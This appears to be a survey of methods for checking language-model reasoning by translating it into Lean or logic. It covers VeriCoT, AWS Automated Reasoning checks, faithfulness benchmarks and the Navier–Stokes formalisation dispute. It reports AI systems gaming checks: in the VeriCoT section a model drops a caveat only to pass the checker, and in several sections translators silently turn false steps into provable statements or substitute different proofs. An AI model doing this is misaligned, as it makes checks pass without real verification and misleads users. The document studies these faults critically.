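Safe failed to translate 6.4% of the steps and deliberately left another 23% unchecked. (The paper reports that 72.2% were translated, but its counts give 70.6%.) GPT-4o was instructed to exempt only simple steps that it was confident about, yet the exempted steps came from correct solutions less often than steps overall, 51% of which did. Steps that only repeat earlier ones may partly explain this.

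A proof raises the chance that the final answer is right only from 51% to 57%, partly because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. When a proof fails, the step may be false, undetermined, or true but too hard for the prover. Safe puts all three cases in the same state because it never tries to prove a step's negation.

A correct step can also fail because its translation into Lean is wrong. In one worked example from GPT-4o's instructions, a step sets x = 2 in a·x + 3 = x − 5 and correctly finds a = −3. The Lean version sets x = 3, which would make a equal to −5/3, so the statement is false and has no proof. GPT-4o-mini compared the Lean statements with the original steps and rated 18.6% of the statements a poor match.

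Liu and colleagues did not try to find individual errors. They used the states to choose the best of five solutions to each problem. A small neural network turned each solution's sequence of states into a score, and Safe combined this with the score from a process reward model, a language model trained to rate how promising each step is. These are the percentages of right answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

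| Way of choosing an answer | Llama 3.1 (8B) | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| A single solution | 49.1 | 76.9 |
| Majority vote among five | 50.5 | 78.9 |
| Lean states only | 55.1 | 78.9 |
| Best reward model alone | 58.1 | 79.8 |
| Safe | 60.0 | 80.4 |
| Perfect choice among five | 70.8 | 87.8 |

Safe did best in 11 of 12 combinations of model and problem set, mostly by small margins. Its 0.6-point lead with GPT-4o amounts to three problems.

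### Arguments that rest on a document

Legal and medical arguments usually leave some premises unstated, so a checker has to supply them before a solver can check much of the reasoning. *VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that goes through the steps in order and keeps a growing set of accepted statements. If those statements neither prove nor contradict a step, a language model proposes premises from the question, the document or common knowledge. The system translates the premises into formal logic, drops any that contradict the accepted statements, and runs the solver again.

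In their example, a document grants benefits to children under 21 who live with a parent. The model has to decide whether Charlie qualified in 2023:

1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. The question states this.
2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. This needs a premise from common knowledge, that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth.
3. A child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies. This follows from the document's more generous rule.
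4. Charlie qualifies. This follows from the earlier steps.

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on reasoning by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also did the translating. BioASQ contains questions about abstracts of biomedical papers, and SARA contains questions about whether US tax rules apply to a described case. All figures are percentages.

| Collection | Arguments that passed | Passed without added premises | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers overall |
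|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2 | 3.3 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | 25.3 | 2.9 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| SARA | 15.2 | 0.6 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

On ProofWriter, a pass is good evidence that the answer is right. It is much weaker evidence for the biomedical and tax arguments, because only about 86 and 56 of them passed, so chance could explain both differences.

Most failures were steps that VeriCoT could not find enough premises to support. It also found a contradiction in a biomedical argument, which concluded that connexin hemichannels (pores in cell membranes) could deliver very large drug molecules. The document gave an upper limit of 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and VeriCoT had added the premise that such drugs are heavier than that.

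VeriCoT rejected a tax argument because one step said there "might be jurisdictional implications", and VeriCoT's logic cannot express possibility. After seeing the error, the model deleted this caveat and the argument passed, although the deletion corrected no mistake. With this kind of feedback, the pass rate on SARA rose from 15.2% to 25.2%, but right answers rose only from 80.0% to 81.4%. A higher pass rate may therefore show mainly that the model now writes what the checker can process.

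### Answers checked against a rule book

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a service called Automated Reasoning checks, which tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain how it works. A language model first translates the rule book into variables and logical rules, which experts can inspect and correct. For each answer, three language models separately translate the facts of the case and the chatbot's claim. If their translations differ in meaning, the service reports an ambiguity. Otherwise an SMT solver returns one of four results:

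- impossible: the facts contradict the rules
- invalid: the rules and facts contradict the claim
- valid: the rules and facts entail the claim
- satisfiable: the claim is undetermined

The service tests for impossible facts first, because it would otherwise approve any claim about them.

In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and a chatbot replies that this isn't enough. Entry with the normal senior discount costs $35.75 including tax, but visitors can also buy credits at 60 cents per dollar of admission. Using credits reduces the discount but still lowers the total to about $35.34. The service returns "satisfiable" and gives one scenario where the visitor gets in and another where the visitor buys no credits and can't get in. This is better than the verdict of two Claude models, which called the chatbot's answer valid. It is still too lenient, because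 the visitor asked whether entry was possible at all, and buying credits made it possible.

AWS advertises 99% accuracy, but its wording varies. The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), does not explain how AWS measured the figure. *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes it as accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026) says only "up to 99% accuracy".

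The closest figure in the paper by An, Bayless and colleagues is 99.4% for soundness, which they define as 100% minus the percentage of all checked answers that were wrongly approved. A checker that approved nothing would therefore score 100%. They tested the checker on 563 answers to questions about policy documents, with three runs each. They created flawed answers by removing conditions from correct ones, reversing claims or merging contradictory conditions. No one had corrected the translated rules.

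| Checker | Correct answers approved | Flawed answers approved | Soundness | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Reasoning checks | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 99.4% | 42.4% |
| LINC, an older system using a prover | 75 of 1,131 | 1 of 558 | 99.9% | 37.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 622 of 1,131 | 49 of 558 | 97.1% | 67.0% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares a model's responses | 976 of 1,131 | 118 of 558 | 93.0% | 83.8% |

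The service approved only 15% of the correct answers, so "99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" is a misleading description of this result. However, 94% of the answers it approved were correct. Amazon's researchers argue that wrong approvals harm regulated businesses far more than unnecessary rejections, after which a chatbot can revise the answer or pass it to a person.

Correcting the rules by hand helps. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and reduced wrong approvals from two to none in a test of 62 answers. Only about a third of the tests were new to the people who made the corrections. One error they had to fix was a missed exception. The translated rules denied a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, but granted one to anyone denied boarding. Each rule is reasonable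 alone, but they contradict each other when a passenger is denied boarding on a flight that operated, so together they made that case logically impossible.

Bad translations are also a common cause of wrong results. AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* advises users to check the translation first, because the mathematical part is usually correct.

### Ontologies

An ontology is a formal description of the concepts in a field. It lists classes such as "whale", their individual members, and statements about how these are related. Language models can draft one from ordinary text. Most ontologies use a description logic, which is less expressive than first-order logic, but a program can always determine whether the statements are consistent, given enough time. Programs that do this, such as HermiT and Pellet, are called reasoners.

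Suppose a model writes these statements:

1. Every whale is a mammal.
2. Every whale is a fish.
3. Nothing is both a mammal and a fish.

To test the class "whale", a reasoner assumes there is a single whale, w, and applies the statements to it. The first two make w both a mammal and a fish, which the third rules out, so the class can have no members. If a statement offers alternatives, such as "every whale has teeth or baleen", the reasoner tries each one and reports an empty class only if they all lead to contradictions. If a statement requires something else to exist, such as a mother for every whale, the reasoner adds it and continues. It also checks for repeating patterns so that it doesn't add mothers forever.

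The ontology as a whole is still consistent, because all three statements are true in a world without whales, but adding "Moby is a whale" makes it inconsistent. Like a vacuous theorem, a class that can have no members is useless but mostly harmless until someone adds a member.

If the author leaves out the third statement, the reasoner finds no contradiction, because a whale could then be both. Such statements are easy to forget because they seem obvious. A reasoner also accepts a false statement that conflicts with nothing else, such as "every whale is a fish" on its own.

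### Missing premises and unsound steps

An undetermined result means that the premises neither prove nor disprove the step. The step is true in at least one case that fits the premises and false in another. Unlike a time-out, this is a definite finding.

But an undetermined step is not always a mistake. Most people would accept "Rex is a dog, so Rex is an animal" and reject "Rex is a dog, so Rex is brown". A solver returns "undetermined" for both, because it treats "animal" and "brown" as labels without meaning, and the two inferences have the same form. Each becomes valid with one more premise, "every dog is an animal" or "every dog is brown", but logic alone cannot show which of those premises is true.

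A step can always be made valid by adding a premise. If the premises are P and the step is S, adding "if P then S" is enough, and this addition is consistent with P unless P contradicts S. A system that could add any premise would therefore approve every step that the existing premises do not contradict. VeriCoT guards against this by asking a language model whether each added premise is acceptable. The model accepted 84% of the common-knowledge premises in the tax arguments and 93% in the biomedical ones. A language model therefore still makes the hardest judgement, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the system cannot guarantee that its premises are correct.

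A missing premise can also hide a contradiction. In the example about Charlie, the premise that Feng and colleagues use sets only an upper limit on Charlie's age. If the argument had said "at most 15" instead of "at most 18", the claim would be undetermined, because a ten-year-old is both at most 18 and at most 15. Feng and colleagues write that VeriCoT would have reported a contradiction, but for that it would need another premise, that someone born in 2005 is at least 17 in 2023.

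In a similar case from the ProofWriter tests, a model wrote that the only creature that eats another is the mouse, which eats the tiger. VeriCoT reported this claim as unsupported, but it is false, because in the text the rabbit also eats the dog. VeriCoT had not added that fact to its premises, so the solver could not detect the contradiction.

A solver can give an example of how the step might fail. Automated Reasoning checks returns two scenarios with each undetermined claim, one where it is true and one where it is false. In tests on companies' policies, a language model that received this feedback turned 69% of the undetermined answers into valid ones within five rounds, for instance by adding a missing condition. A person can also use the scenarios to judge the step. If the scenario where the step fails is absurd, such as a dog that is not an animal, the argument only lacks an obvious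 premise. If it is an ordinary one, such as a dog that is not brown, the step is unsound.

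## Does the formal translation say what the original argument said?

Lean and logic solvers can check only the formal translation of a prose argument. Take the unsound step from the previous section, "n is even, so n+2 is a multiple of 4". If the translator writes "n+2 is a multiple of 2" instead, Lean will accept a proof of it, and the user will believe the original step is sound.

A translation is faithful if it means the same as the original, errors included. The example is a silent correction, which turns an invalid step into a true formal statement. The opposite fault, error induction, turns a valid step into a false statement and so causes a false alarm. A false alarm leads someone to recheck the step, but a silent correction gives nobody a reason to. Every system that checks prose through a formal language can fail in this way, including the step-checkers Safe, MATP and VeriCoT.

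### Translating steps with deliberate errors

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) measured both faults without needing correct translations for comparison. They started with ProcessBench, a collection of 3,400 model-written solutions to problems from GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and kept the 1,179 solutions that human experts had found free of errors. GPT-5.2 split these into steps and recorded which earlier steps each one used. Removing steps that only introduce notation left 12,784.

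GPT-5.2 then altered each step to make it invalid but still plausible, for example by changing 2 × 54 = 108 to 2 × 54 = 118. On average, three language models judged 97.8% of the alterations effective. People checked 219 of the alterations and agreed with GPT-5.2's judgement on 95.9%.

A translator turns both versions of a step into Lean statements without proofs. The prover DeepSeek-Prover-V2 then gets two attempts at each statement and its negation. With N pairs of steps, the benchmark defines three rates:

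- The false negative rate (FNR) measures error induction. It is the number of valid steps whose translation the prover refuted, divided by N.
- The false positive rate (FPR) measures silent correction. It is the number of altered steps whose translation the prover proved, divided by N.
- The autoformalisation failure rate (AFFR) is the number of steps of either kind for which the translator gave no usable Lean statement, divided by 2N.

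Together they give a lower bound on the share of unfaithful translations:

UFLB = ½FNR + ½FPR + AFFR

FNR and FPR are each halved because each covers only half of the 2N steps. For example, suppose the prover refutes 5 valid steps and proves 40 altered ones in 100 pairs, and the translator fails on 10 of the 200 steps. The bound is then 2.5% + 20% + 5% = 27.5%, or 55 faults in 200 translations.

The true share can be higher. A statement that the prover can neither prove nor refute does not count as a fault, and neither does semantic drift, in which the translation has the right truth value but the wrong meaning. Some absurd translators show how the score works:

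| Translator's output | FNR | FPR | AFFR | UFLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| always "0 = 0" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| always "0 = 1" | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| "0 = 0" for valid steps, "0 = 1" for invalid ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last translator, an example from Cornish and colleagues, gets a perfect score while discarding everything in the step except whether it is valid.

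### Why the best specialised translator hides the most errors

Cornish and colleagues tested four small models trained to translate into Lean (Goedel, StepFun, Kimina and Herald) and four general models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Qwen Plus).

| Measure | Specialised translators | General models |
|---|---|---|
| Error induction | lowest for Goedel | low for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
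| Silent correction | high for all on GSM8K; highest for Goedel on the three harder sets | lower than for the specialised translators |
| No usable statement | under 10% on the three harder sets for Goedel only; most frequent for Herald | generally less frequent |
| Lower bound on unfaithfulness | best for Goedel, then StepFun, Kimina and Herald | better than Goedel on every set for Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |

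Goedel was the best specialised translator of valid steps but the worst at preserving errors on the harder problems. Cornish and colleagues suggest that both results come from its training. Developers fine-tune such models to produce correct Lean, so the models learn to interpret whatever they receive as a true statement. This helps with valid steps, because the model may supply a condition that the author left unstated, but it also removes the errors from invalid ones.

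This pattern arises partly from how FPR is calculated. FPR is the share of all altered steps that a model silently corrects, including those it fails to translate. Herald cannot silently correct a step it fails to translate, whereas Goedel has more chances to do so because it fails less often. But the trade-off is not inevitable, since the best general models failed less often than most specialised ones and also made fewer silent corrections.

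The comparison between the two groups is not entirely even. The general models had instructions not to correct mistakes, which included the false sum 5000 + 4000 + 8000 = 14365 as an example to translate exactly as written. Cornish and colleagues describe no such instruction for the specialised translators, which are also much smaller.

Cornish and colleagues also repeated the specialised translators' test using fixed rules to alter the steps, such as changing the last number in a step. The share of altered steps whose translations were provable rose by about 11 percentage points for Goedel on MATH and OlympiadBench and by 9 on Omni-MATH, but changed by less than 2 points for Kimina and Herald. They think cruder errors are easier for a strong model to notice and repair. The rules also sometimes leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd". This probably explains only part of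 Goedel's rise, because the other translators received the same steps.

The combined bound weights both faults equally, which is why Goedel leads the specialised group despite its silent corrections. Someone choosing a translator to detect errors should look at FPR first.

### How a false step becomes provable

Not every "silent correction" in the benchmark corrects anything. In these examples, the step is false and the formal statement is provable:

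| Translator | Altered step | Formal statement | Why it is provable |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | 2 × 54 = 118 | 2 × 54 = 108 | the translator repaired the number |
| GPT-5.2 | a line segment has length 12 (in fact 13) | 12 = 12 | nothing about the segment remains |
| Qwen Plus | 1/(n²+5n+4) = 1/((n+2)(n+3)) | the same equation for natural numbers n | Lean rounds both fractions down to 0 |
| Kimina | if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (in fact 45) | the same claim with x a natural number | no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5 |
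| Claude Opus 4.7 | change = amount paid + total cost | the same equation, assuming that equation | the conclusion is also a hypothesis |

The Lean code alone is enough to detect some of these errors. A vacuity check would flag Kimina's theorem, and comparing Claude's conclusion with its hypothesis would show that one repeats the other. StepFun's statement is an ordinary true equation, so the change is visible only by comparing it with the original.

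Error induction often happens because the translator leaves out a condition. One valid step was that the cubes of a, b and c, the three roots of x³ + 3x − 1, add up to 3. Herald kept the condition abc = 1 but dropped the fact that the numbers are roots. The prover refuted the translation with 1, −1 and −1, whose product is 1 and whose cubes add up to −1.

### Comparing formal statements with each other

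If a trusted reference translation of a statement exists, a program can try to prove that it and the new translation imply each other. Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues, in *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization*, developed BEq+, an automated measure that correlates strongly with human judgement, and released 3,752 annotated examples for testing such measures. The reference has to be correct, though, and *Ground False* reports that between 4.8% and 60.0% of the reference statements in six benchmarks were unfaithful.

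*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a way to check a translation without a reference. A language model reads the prose statement and writes "probes", some of which should follow from it and some of which should not. The program translates the probes into Lean and checks which ones follow from the candidate translation. For example, "f is continuous at every point" should imply "f is continuous at 0", so a translation of the first that does not imply the second is suspect. To get more informative probes, the program also alters the original statement in a known way, such as by dropping a hypothesis, and asks for probes that distinguish the two versions.

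On a benchmark of 2,183 pairs of prose and Lean statements, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A language model acting as judge detected 63.3%, and type checking 41.2%. (The last figure is puzzling, because the paper defines its unfaithful translations as well-typed.)

With a perfect prover, every equivalence test would classify any two true theorems as equivalent. "There are infinitely many odd numbers" and "there are infinitely many primes" mean different things, but each implies the other, because a prover can ignore the hypothesis and prove the conclusion directly. The tests work only because they limit the prover to simple methods and a short time (30 seconds per query in Mohammad and Sheikh's test), so a stronger prover could make them worse.

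The probes also need translating, so an error shared by the statement and its probes can go undetected. Mohammad and Sheikh acknowledge another limitation, which they call convention drift. If the translation follows a different notational convention and every probe gives the same result under both conventions, the method does not detect the difference.

### Translating back into prose

A round-trip test translates the formal version back into prose and compares the result with the original. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) add a third translation, from the new prose back into logic, so that an SMT solver can compare the two formal versions. They tested this on 150 rules from the Texas Transportation Code and 77 from the Parks and Wildlife Code. The weakness just described doesn't arise for traffic rules because they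 are not theorems. Two rules are equivalent only if they give the same result in every possible case, and the solver can return a case where they differ.

When the formal versions disagree, a language model looks for the first translation that went wrong, and the system redoes that one and those after it, up to three times. With Claude Opus 4.6, this method worked best. It lost its lead with GPT-5.2, which was unreliable at finding the faulty translation, but it led again when Claude did that step and GPT-5.2 did the rest.

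Amrollahi and colleagues then used a separate, smaller language model to test whether each original rule and its back-translation imply each other. Rules that failed the solver's comparison showed 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning as rules that passed. A failed comparison is therefore a useful warning, though the error may be in a later translation rather than the first.

Amrollahi and colleagues point out that agreement between the two formal versions does not prove that either is faithful. For example, once StepFun has changed 2 × 54 = 118 to 2 × 54 = 108, the back-translation and the second formal version will both contain 108. The solver will then find the two formal versions equivalent, and only a comparison with the original prose can reveal that the argument contained an error.

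### Matching phrase with phrase

Judges can compare the formal translation directly with the original argument. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) accept a translation only if it compiles and two language models from different families approve it. In a random audit, the decisions made under this rule matched the majority decision of human reviewers on 91.5% of statements.

A single verdict on a translation does not show where the error is, and the meaning of a statement often depends on earlier pages. In Sheldon Axler's linear algebra textbook, **F** stands for either the real or the complex numbers. One published Lean version of an exercise covers only the complex case, which is easy to miss without the earlier definition. An error like this affects every later theorem that uses the statement.

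In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, FaithAlign, to test whether models can find such faults. Four experts linked phrases in 460 prose statements and their contexts to the matching Lean code, and marked each of the 4,982 links as faithful or unfaithful. A link can also have nothing on one side, for instance when the Lean version omits a condition.

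GPT-6 Astra did best of eight models at finding the 750 unfaithful links, with an F1 score of 47.8%. It found every defect in 34.3% of the defective statements, and in only 4.5% of those with at least two defects. Most of the defects it missed were ones it never linked to anything, rather than ones it linked and judged wrongly.

The same model was, however, good at deciding whether to accept or reject a translation. Its verdicts on whole statements had a balanced accuracy of 93.1%, the average of its accuracy on faithful statements and its accuracy on unfaithful ones. One correctly identified defect is enough to reject a translation, but someone repairing it needs a full list of its defects.

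These verdicts also depended on context that the experts had selected by hand. In a second test, Feng, Mao and colleagues withheld the prose context, so that 85 statements could each be read in two ways, one that made the translation faithful and one that made it unfaithful. Astra classified only 28.2% of these as undecidable, 46.3% as unfaithful and 25.5% as faithful. With the context for each reading restored, it judged both readings correctly in 96.9% of cases. Astra could therefore apply a convention it was given, but it usually gave a verdict even when the convention was missing.

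### Proofs that do not follow their source

A prose proof can also differ from its Lean version even when both prove the same theorem. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) explains that Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal by definition. For example, Euclid proves that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal too. He assumes that the sides are unequal, constructs a point D and derives a contradiction. Lean's kernel would also accept a proof that reflects the triangle onto itself, but that proof would not check Euclid's reasoning.

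Gui, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, measured how closely models follow a given proof. They made 2,637 small edits to problems from two standard collections, miniF2F and MATH-500. Each edit changed a number, changed a symbol or deleted the justification for a step. A language model judged whether the Lean output kept the edit or reverted to the original. The table gives the percentage of edits to proofs that each model kept, first for miniF2F and then for MATH-500, excluding unclear cases.

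| Model | Changed number | Changed symbol | Deleted justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover (1.7B) | 7.3 / 5.2 | 3.6 / 8.1 | 42.6 / 59.7 |
| Kimina-Prover (8B) | 5.3 / 2.9 | 8.3 / 3.1 | 18.5 / 37.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | 8.3 / 6.4 | 7.9 / 8.5 | 25.0 / 35.2 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 10.1 / 6.6 | 2.6 / 9.2 | 37.1 / 39.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 4.1 | 21.4 / 36.5 |
| ProofBridge | 39.4 / 41.4 | 44.9 / 41.4 | 13.6 / 27.7 |
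| ProofFlow | 32.6 / 24.4 | 27.0 / 20.2 | 28.6 / 32.9 |

ProofBridge and ProofFlow, the only two systems built to translate proofs, kept far more of the changed numbers and symbols than the others, but still changed most of them back. For example, given a proof that contained "Rewrite 4 as 5²", ProofBridge wrote 4 = 2². The smallest Kimina model scored best on deleted justifications mainly because it often left the whole proof empty, which counts as preserving the gap.

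ProofBridge preserved about 80% of the edits to theorem statements in miniF2F when translating them, roughly twice its rate for edits to proofs. An altered line in a proof conflicts with the theorem and the surrounding lines, and a model can infer the original line from them.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the most faithful translators in FaithformBench but among the least faithful in the study by Gui and colleagues. FaithformBench gave it single steps and forbade corrections, while Gui and colleagues gave it whole proofs and asked for Lean code that compiles. The difference in instructions probably matters, since a faithful translation of a false step often cannot compile as a finished proof. When the goal is to check a proof, it is better to ask the model to preserve errors and mark gaps with "sorry".

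### The dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and one of the Millennium Prize problems is whether their smooth solutions can break down. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that they can, which it had also written in Lean (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). According to noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work*, an internal model found the proof in about 88 hours, and GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

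Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean code does not verify the prose paper. They first show the problem on a small scale. The polynomial p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, because it equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). They gave GPT-6 Astra a "proof" of this that used the wrong factorisation, (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is −1 at x = 0, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a correct proof using the right factors instead. When they gave it a correct proof about symmetric matrices, it returned a different correct proof.

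They then describe two mismatches in OpenAI's work. The first concerns an equation solved by splitting a function F into waves. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of the solution using m + 4 derivatives of F. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires m + 5.

This mismatch gives no reason to doubt the paper's bound, which a short count confirms. Write k for the frequency of a wave:

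1. If F has m + 4 bounded derivatives, its waves shrink like 1/|k|ᵐ⁺⁴.
2. Taking m derivatives multiplies a wave by at most about |k|ᵐ.
3. By an earlier bound in the paper, solving the equation multiplies it by at most about |k|.
4. The result shrinks like 1/|k|³, and in two dimensions the sum over all frequencies is finite for any exponent above 2.

The Lean proof obtains a finite sum with exponent 4, which requires one more derivative of F. That derivative exists because F is smooth.

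The second mismatch is in a proof that two solutions of a constructed problem have the same velocity. The paper bounds a pressure term using only the size of the difference w between the two velocities in a region. The Lean bound also depends on how fast w changes from place to place, and it comes from a different chain of inequalities. Bastounis and colleagues show that the paper's bound does not follow from Lean's. However, both bounds are used to prove that w is zero. Once that is proved, both sides of the paper's inequality are zero, so the inequality is true, but Lean has not checked the paper's derivation of it.

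Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the prose proof is wrong, and they accept that "The Lean code merely tells us that the theorem is correct". If the formal theorem's statement and definitions are right, it does not depend on the paper. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the repository that holds the code, the theorem covers every positive viscosity. The version for unbounded space states that, for some smooth starting conditions and a smooth external force, no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. This is one of the alternatives in the official description of the problem, and the two mismatches do not affect it.

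The mismatches do matter to a mathematician who wants to learn from the paper or reuse its lemmas. Someone who cites the bound with m + 4 derivatives cannot rely on the Lean proof to support it. But two mismatches in a paper of more than 120 pages do not show how much of the rest matches the code. Bastounis and colleagues suspect there are more and link to an AI search for them, but they do not measure the share of lemmas that match.

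They attribute the mismatches to how such systems work. The model revises its Lean code, using the prose as a guide, until Lean accepts some proof of the theorem, and nothing in this loop rewards staying close to the prose. Translating the finished Lean proof back into prose would not be enough to show whether the two arguments match, because someone would still have to check that translation and compare its reasoning with the paper's. *Unit* (2026), which describes a proof checker, proposes organising both proofs the same way to make them easier to compare. Each notion in a detailed prose proof would have one formal definition with the same name, so that a reader could follow the two proofs side by side.

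### Can any translator resolve every ambiguity?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove a theorem about the limits of translation. In their example, they define n as the smallest natural number for which a certain polynomial equation has no solution in natural numbers, set r = 1/(n + 1), and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if such an n exists.

The equation x₁ + x₂ = n has a solution for every natural number n, because x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 always work, so there is no smallest n without a solution. Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. A careless translation therefore gets n = 0 and r = 1, and Lean accepts the identity about a number that the author never defined.

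The theorem covers lists of all such equations with at least nine unknowns besides n. No program can always decide whether n exists, even with an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. More elaborate definitions, which alternate "for all" and "there exists", make the question harder without limit. Bastounis and colleagues summarise this by calling faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

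The summary is stronger than the theorem, which applies only to a translator, human or machine, that must always give either a faithful translation or a correct finding that none exists. The theorem doesn't cover a translator that may answer "I don't know", or one that leaves the question open in the formal text by adding the hypothesis that a suitable n exists and marking it as unproved. With the hypothesis marked, the reader can see exactly what the author assumed.

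The theorem also doesn't explain the Navier–Stokes mismatches. Both of the paper's bounds are unambiguous, so a translator could have copied them into Lean as written. The Lean code differs because the model proved other bounds that were enough for the final theorem.

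## How common are defective formal statements and definitions, and what finds them?

Even formal statements that experts have reviewed are often wrong. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public collection of mathematical problems that Google DeepMind and others have stated in Lean. A later audit of 100 statements from the collection found at least 14 that did not match their source. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues wrote 50 statements by hand and reviewed them in depth. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of them.

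Such collections are benchmarks for AI provers, so a bad statement misleads everyone who tests a prover on it. The widest audit, by Ammanamanchi and colleagues, covers five older Lean benchmarks: miniF2F (competition problems), ProofNet (undergraduate textbooks), FormalMath (school olympiads to undergraduate mathematics), CombiBench (combinatorics) and ProverBench (mostly textbook examples). They checked 13 versions of these benchmarks, including copies and corrected editions, with 10,318 problems in total.

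### Where the faults come from

Ammanamanchi and colleagues sort faults by where they arise:

| Group | Kind of fault | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Specification: something left out or added | an inequality problem loses its second question, "determine when equality occurs" |
| Fidelity | Formalisation: a mistranslation | "x divides y" becomes the quotient x/y |
| Fidelity | Domain or definition: the wrong number system or concept | an indefinite integral becomes a definite one |
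| Fidelity | Lean encoding: a Lean convention changes the meaning | 5 − 7 = 0 for natural numbers |
| Evaluation | Proof acceptance: the test accepts a proof it should reject | a proof cites an axiom planted in the file |
| Maintenance | Decay: the library changes under the statement | a statement no longer compiles |
| Maintenance | Benchmark defect: the problem itself is wrong | two variables change places in a formula |

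The last example, a problem from ProverBench, gives the whole-number solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy as x + u√3 = (2 + √3)ⁿ, where u = y − 2x. For n = 1 this means x = 2, u = 1 and y = 5, but then the left side of the equation is 28 and the right side is 40. The correct formula has u + x√3 in place of x + u√3. Because the error is in the problem itself, a faithful translation would preserve it.

Omitting the question makes a problem easier, which the paper says is the usual effect of a specification error, but omitting a hypothesis makes a theorem stronger, and so possibly false. Omitting a hypothesis can also be harmless, as in one of the paper's main examples, a ProofNet exercise about a linear map T on a finite-dimensional space V. The exercise is to show that V has a subspace U that meets the null space of T only in 0 and has the same image under T as the whole of V. The Lean version omits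 "finite-dimensional", which the paper describes as essential, but the result holds for every vector space. This is because any subspace has a complement (given the axiom of choice, which Lean includes), and a complement of the null space has both properties.

### How static checkers work

A static checker inspects a theorem's statement without trying to prove the theorem. For example, when it finds a subtraction a − b of natural numbers, it tries to prove the condition that makes the subtraction safe, b ≤ a, from the theorem's hypotheses. It tries three standard Lean tactics on this "guard" and issues a warning if they all fail. The same method works for division, where the guard is that the denominator is not zero, and for square roots and logarithms.

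FormalMath problem 5164 shows what an unguarded subtraction can do. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N contains everything in M and also the number 1. The Lean version asks for a proof that M is a proper subset of N, but it uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b becomes 0 whenever it should be negative:

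| b | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b² − 4b + 5 in ordinary arithmetic | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| b² − 4b + 5 in Lean's natural numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 17 |

In Lean, N no longer contains 1 or 2, while M still contains 2. N is now a proper subset of M, the reverse of what the prover has to show. The guard is 4b ≤ b², which is false for b = 1, so the checker cannot prove it and issues a warning.

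The tactics prove only about 60% of the guards that hold, so many of the warnings are false alarms. The vacuity and counterexample checks produce certificates instead of warnings. The counterexample check tries integers from −10 to 10 and small lists.

### What the audit counted

Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 4,833 findings and class 398 of them as mechanically proven. The table combines their counts for the seven versions of miniF2F.

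| Benchmark | Problems | Findings | Proven |
|---|---|---|---|
| FormalMath, full | 5,560 | 3,250 | 141 |
| FormalMath, short | 425 | 213 | 6 |
| ProverBench | 325 | 370 | 208 |
| ProofNet, original | 371 | 82 | 5 |
| ProofNet, corrected | 371 | 67 | 1 |
| miniF2F, seven versions | 3,166 | 773 | 36 |
| CombiBench | 100 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 10,318 | 4,833 | 398 |

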